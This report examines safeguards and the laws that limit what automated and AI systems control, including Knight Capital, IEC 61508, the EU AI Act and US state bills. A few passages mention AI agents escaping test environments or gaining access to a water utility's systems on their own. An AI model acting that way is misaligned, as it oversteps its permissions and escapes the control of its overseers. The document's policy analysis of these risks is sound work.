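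A simple safeguard can still be dangerous. The piece of metal in the Fermi reactor was about as simple as a safeguard can be, but it could come loose and reach the coolant. An engineer therefore has to consider where a safeguard could end up and what it could block, as well as its electrical connections.

Safeguards can also change how people behave. One Therac-25 operator testified that her training had led her to believe the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The Therac-20's interlocks may also have hidden a software fault. If that software had hurt someone, AECL might have found the error before reusing some of the same routines in the Therac-25. Repeated interlock trips can reveal a problem elsewhere, but only if someone investigates them.

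A needless shutdown does little harm if stopping is safe. If a radiation machine shuts off its beam, the patient can return later. But when a Spanish solar plant disconnected in 2025, it raised the voltage for the other plants. Suppose a plant has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100 million accident, and a safeguard prevents 99 percent of these accidents but shuts the plant down needlessly once every ten years. The safeguard saves an expected $99,000 a year. If each needless shutdown costs $10,000, the shutdowns cost an average of $1,000 a year. If each one does $1 million of damage, they cost $100,000 a year, slightly more than the safeguard saves.

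## Laws and standards that restrict what automated systems control

The owner of a plant pays for its safeguards, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the plant, so owners may install too few unless laws and standards require more. Each law or standard needs a trigger, which is the fact about a system that brings it under the rule. A connection trigger is based on what the system controls or sends output to, such as a reactor or a stock exchange. A capability trigger is based on how powerful the system is, which legislators usually judge by the amount of computation used to train it.

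Several recent laws apply only to systems that both control infrastructure and count as AI, so they don't cover devices like the relays that helped spread the blackouts of 2003 and 2025.

### Safety functions and separate protection

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable equipment that performs a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure behind it gets too high. IEC 61511 adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and similar industries. Equipment falls under these standards because it performs a safety function, whether it is a relay or a computer.

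An engineer who follows these standards works backward from the danger to the reliability that the protection needs. Suppose a tank would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the owner can accept a burst no more than once in 5,000 years. The protection has to cut the rate by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most one time in 500 when needed. That puts it at level 2 of four:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
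|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

If the tank held chlorine and stood near a school, the owner might accept only one burst in 50,000 years, and the same valve would have to meet level 3. IEC 61508 also discourages sophisticated software techniques where the danger is greater, marking the use of AI to correct faults as not recommended at levels 2 to 4.

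Neither standard is a law, but both bind an owner when a regulator or contract requires them. Safety inspectors also often use them as a benchmark for good practice.

General Design Criterion 24, a US regulation dating from 1971, requires a nuclear reactor's protection system to remain adequate after any single failure in the control system or in a part that the two systems share. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces it through licensing and inspection. Suppose a reactor has four temperature sensors and shuts down when any two read too high. The control system may also use one of them, because if that sensor sticks at a low reading and another one fails, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down.

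The criterion limits how much damage a bad control system can do without limiting how sophisticated the system may be, though it requires extra sensors and cables. It is hard to measure how many accidents the criterion has prevented, because there is no comparable group of American reactors without such protection.

### The market access rule and Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange, however complex their software is. They must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

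On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares, lost control of its order router. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code in the router.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares the router had already traded. It did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
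3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On August 1, the eighth server responded to the signal by running Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded.

While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in others, and it lost more than $460 million. The router did not need to be sophisticated to cause this accident. Like MCAS, it kept repeating a command and had no limit on its total effect.

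Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not linked to any automatic stop. Its risk monitor relied on people, who had to know the limits because the screen did not display them. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

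If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $148 million a minute. An automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within a second, though such a low limit might also have interrupted ordinary trading. A stop at $100 million would have acted after about 40 seconds, and the loss would have been about $7 million if it was proportional to the positions.

The market access rule already required an automatic limit of this kind. According to the SEC, Knight had been violating the rule since at least July 2011, and its chief executive's certification for 2012 was defective. Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings. It paid $12 million and accepted a censure and an independent consultant, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The payment was less than 3 percent of what the accident had already cost the firm, so it added little to Knight's existing reasons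 to comply.

WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the case as the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The rule addressed the right danger, but it relied on firms to check themselves, and the SEC penalized Knight only after the loss. One accident is weak evidence of the rule's overall effect, because runaway orders that a control blocked at another firm would not have made the news.

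### The EU's category for critical infrastructure

The EU AI Act has a list of high-risk uses of AI, one of which is in critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft guidelines on the Act, gives three conditions that a system must meet:

- Its intended use is as a safety component.
- It helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
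- The organization using it is a "critical entity", which a government has designated under a separate EU law.

The system must also be AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The Act's introductory recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so an ordinary voltage relay would fall outside the Act no matter how much of the grid depended on it. A program that draws its own conclusions from rules supplied by experts may still count as AI.

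High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must assess and reduce the risks, make the systems accurate, and design them so that people can oversee them. National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

The examples in the draft guidelines show that a system's classification depends heavily on its purpose. Traffic AI is high-risk if it monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, but not if it only offers insights into traffic flow. AI that watches a power grid for signs of instability is also high-risk, but AI that forecasts demand is not if other equipment handles safety. McCann FitzGerald says that systems designed to optimize performance, efficiency or cost are not high-risk unless they also directly protect the infrastructure.

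A system's purpose can be a poor guide to the damage it could do. Suppose an AI runs a city's water pumps and its purpose is to save money by using as little electricity as possible. A hostile person who controlled it might still be able to burst the pipes. On McCann FitzGerald's reading of the EU AI Act, the system is probably not high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes a second way to qualify as a safety component, which the system would probably meet because it covers systems whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cannot settle the matter because they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

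Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider could not avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the system's decisions, or by splitting one system into several modules. AI agents that work together toward a high-risk purpose would count as one system. But the provider defines the purpose and has to assess it before the system goes on the market, so a coding agent would stay outside the category even if it later gained access to a water utility's systems on its own.

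An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready.

McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring theirs into compliance. The exemption gives operators a reason to install systems before the deadline and avoid redesigning them afterward. Infrastructure equipment can last for decades, so the Act may never apply to some of it.

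### American guidance, a research program and two state measures

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners focuses on machine learning, large language models and agents. It advises owners to check whether established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. If they use AI, it advises them to limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. It also recommends sending data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent route into the control network.

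Owners may also acquire AI without looking for it, because manufacturers now build it into some devices. These devices may need an internet connection to work, so CISA suggests that buyers ask whether they can run offline and insist on being able to turn off the AI features. All of this guidance is voluntary. CISA also warns that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for infrastructure, and that existing international AI standards were mostly written for office computing.

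Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2019 as part of a defense bill. The Act set up a two-year program at the national laboratories to study how analog devices and physical controls could isolate the most important parts of the energy system from digital attack. Companies could choose whether to take part, and the Act did not require them to install an analog fallback.

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control infrastructure, fully or partly, to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test each year a plan for running the facility without the AI.

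The version the Montana Legislature enacted requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy, which the operator writes after it has started using the AI. The Act sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for failing to write one. It covers only machine learning that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", a term it does not define. It also directs operators to consider a standard it calls "ISO/IEC 4200", probably meaning ISO/IEC 42001. The duty is now in the Montana Code Annotated, under *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

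The Act's main purpose is to protect the private use of computers from government restrictions. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in infrastructure as one such interest, but the final Act lists only the risk management policy. A Montana county that wanted to require an off switch might therefore have to justify it in court. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* says the change softened the rules. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and says such laws make AI harder to regulate.

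California considered a stricter rule for its own agencies. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows that the bill originally would have prohibited AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. Lawmakers then replaced the prohibition with a requirement that a person monitor the AI in real time and approve each action in advance. If the agency's oversight staff found that this would substantially disrupt the system, they could have reviewed the AI's actions periodically instead.

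Approving every action would take a lot of work. Google's cooling system makes 288 decisions a day, so an agency with ten similar systems would have to approve 2,880 a day. At one minute each, that would take 48 hours, or six people working eight-hour shifts. The exception would have avoided this work, but it would have applied most readily to the fastest systems, which leave people the least time to correct a mistake.

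The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that the bill might cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year. The state fire agency said it already used human oversight for its AI tools but could not say what that cost, so the estimate may include money that agencies already spend.

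Sen. Jerry McNerney's bill to ensure human oversight of AI passed the California Senate overwhelmingly, according to his office's *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. But a committee held the bill on August 13, 2026, near the end of the two-year session, and a bill held that late normally has no further chance of passing. Another California law requires a yearly analysis of the risks that generative AI poses to infrastructure, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*, but that requirement does not limit what AI controls.

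### Human control of nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both statements apply to a system because it is connected to nuclear weapons, however simple the system is.

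The joint statement does not rule out leaving the decision to a person while automating all the warnings that person relies on, whereas the American commitment also covers the information behind the decision. The false alarm of June 1980 shows why that information matters.

Neither statement is a treaty or provides for inspections. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based automation has been part of nuclear operations for decades. They expect a government to accept riskier automation if it fears that a first strike would leave it unable to retaliate. A promise of human control may therefore be least reliable where it is most needed, in countries that fear such a strike and during crises.

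### Rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever the models are connected to. Developers must document each model and publish a summary of its training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must also test such a model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office enforces them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment expanded the office's role.

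California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. StateScoop's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI bill* describes it as transparency requirements and safeguards for leading developers. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report to the state both critical safety incidents and risks from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

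SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The reported harm from the attack on Hugging Face was far below that level. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models list equipment that a capable model may not control.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Linklaters' *A delicate balance California governor rejects landmark AI safety bill* says it would have placed strict obligations on developers of large models and faced strong opposition from Silicon Valley. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He added that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. His objection is an argument for laws that apply based on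 what an AI system is connected to, but the law he signed a year later also depends on a model's size. The legislature never sent him SB 833, which depended on what the AI controlled.

### What each trigger misses

The two triggers, and the combined kind, would cover different cases:

| Case | Connection trigger, any device | Connection trigger, AI only | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's order router | Yes, under the market access rule | No | No |
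| A voltage relay at a Spanish solar plant | Yes, under rules for connecting to the grid | No, because it follows a fixed rule | No |
| AI that adjusts a chemical plant's valves to save energy | Partly: safety standards cover the separate protection system | Probably not in the EU, because chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list | Only if it uses a very large model |
| OpenAI's agents during the tests of July 2026 | No, because nobody had put them in charge of infrastructure | No | Yes, through duties on the developer |

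Connection rules that apply to any device don't go out of date when the device changes. The market access rule, for example, applies unchanged when a broker replaces a simple router with an AI agent. Inspectors also don't need to understand how a system makes decisions to check that a limit on it exists and works.

Rules about what a system may connect to usually start from a list of known connections, so they miss a modem that a contractor forgot to record or a connection that the system makes on its own. They also have to cover a very large number of owners, including the smallest water utilities, whereas rules on the largest models would only have to cover the few companies that can train them.

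That small number is a practical argument for capability rules. These rules can also apply before anyone connects a model to anything, which matters if the model might escape during testing. The developer can address a flaw in its test environment, while a water utility can do little about it.

Training computation, however, is only a rough measure of capability and does not measure a model's permissions. Suppose that developers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. In two years, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could do everything that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ can do today, yet it would fall below California's threshold. No computation threshold would have applied to the fixed programs behind the Knight loss and the MCAS crashes.

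Rules of either kind can also delay equipment that would make people safer. This objection applies especially to the EU's infrastructure category because it covers AI that protects people, such as a fire alarm controller, but not AI that only saves money. Suppose an AI leak detector would prevent four gas explosions a year across a country but cause one by shutting off the wrong valve. A rule that eliminated the bad shutdowns but delayed the detector by 16 months would result in a net four more explosions during the delay and one fewer each year afterward, so it would take four years to make up for the delay. If the detector instead caused three explosions a year, the rule would make up for the delay in less than six months.

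Regulators seldom have the figures for such a calculation. An earlier version of California's SB 833 would have helped by requiring reports of certain AI failures in critical infrastructure, including some that people corrected before any harm occurred. Reports would have been due within four hours for failures that posed an urgent threat to public safety and within 14 days for less serious ones. The penalty for not reporting would have been at most $500 a week, which a large company could easily have ignored. Lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill stalled.
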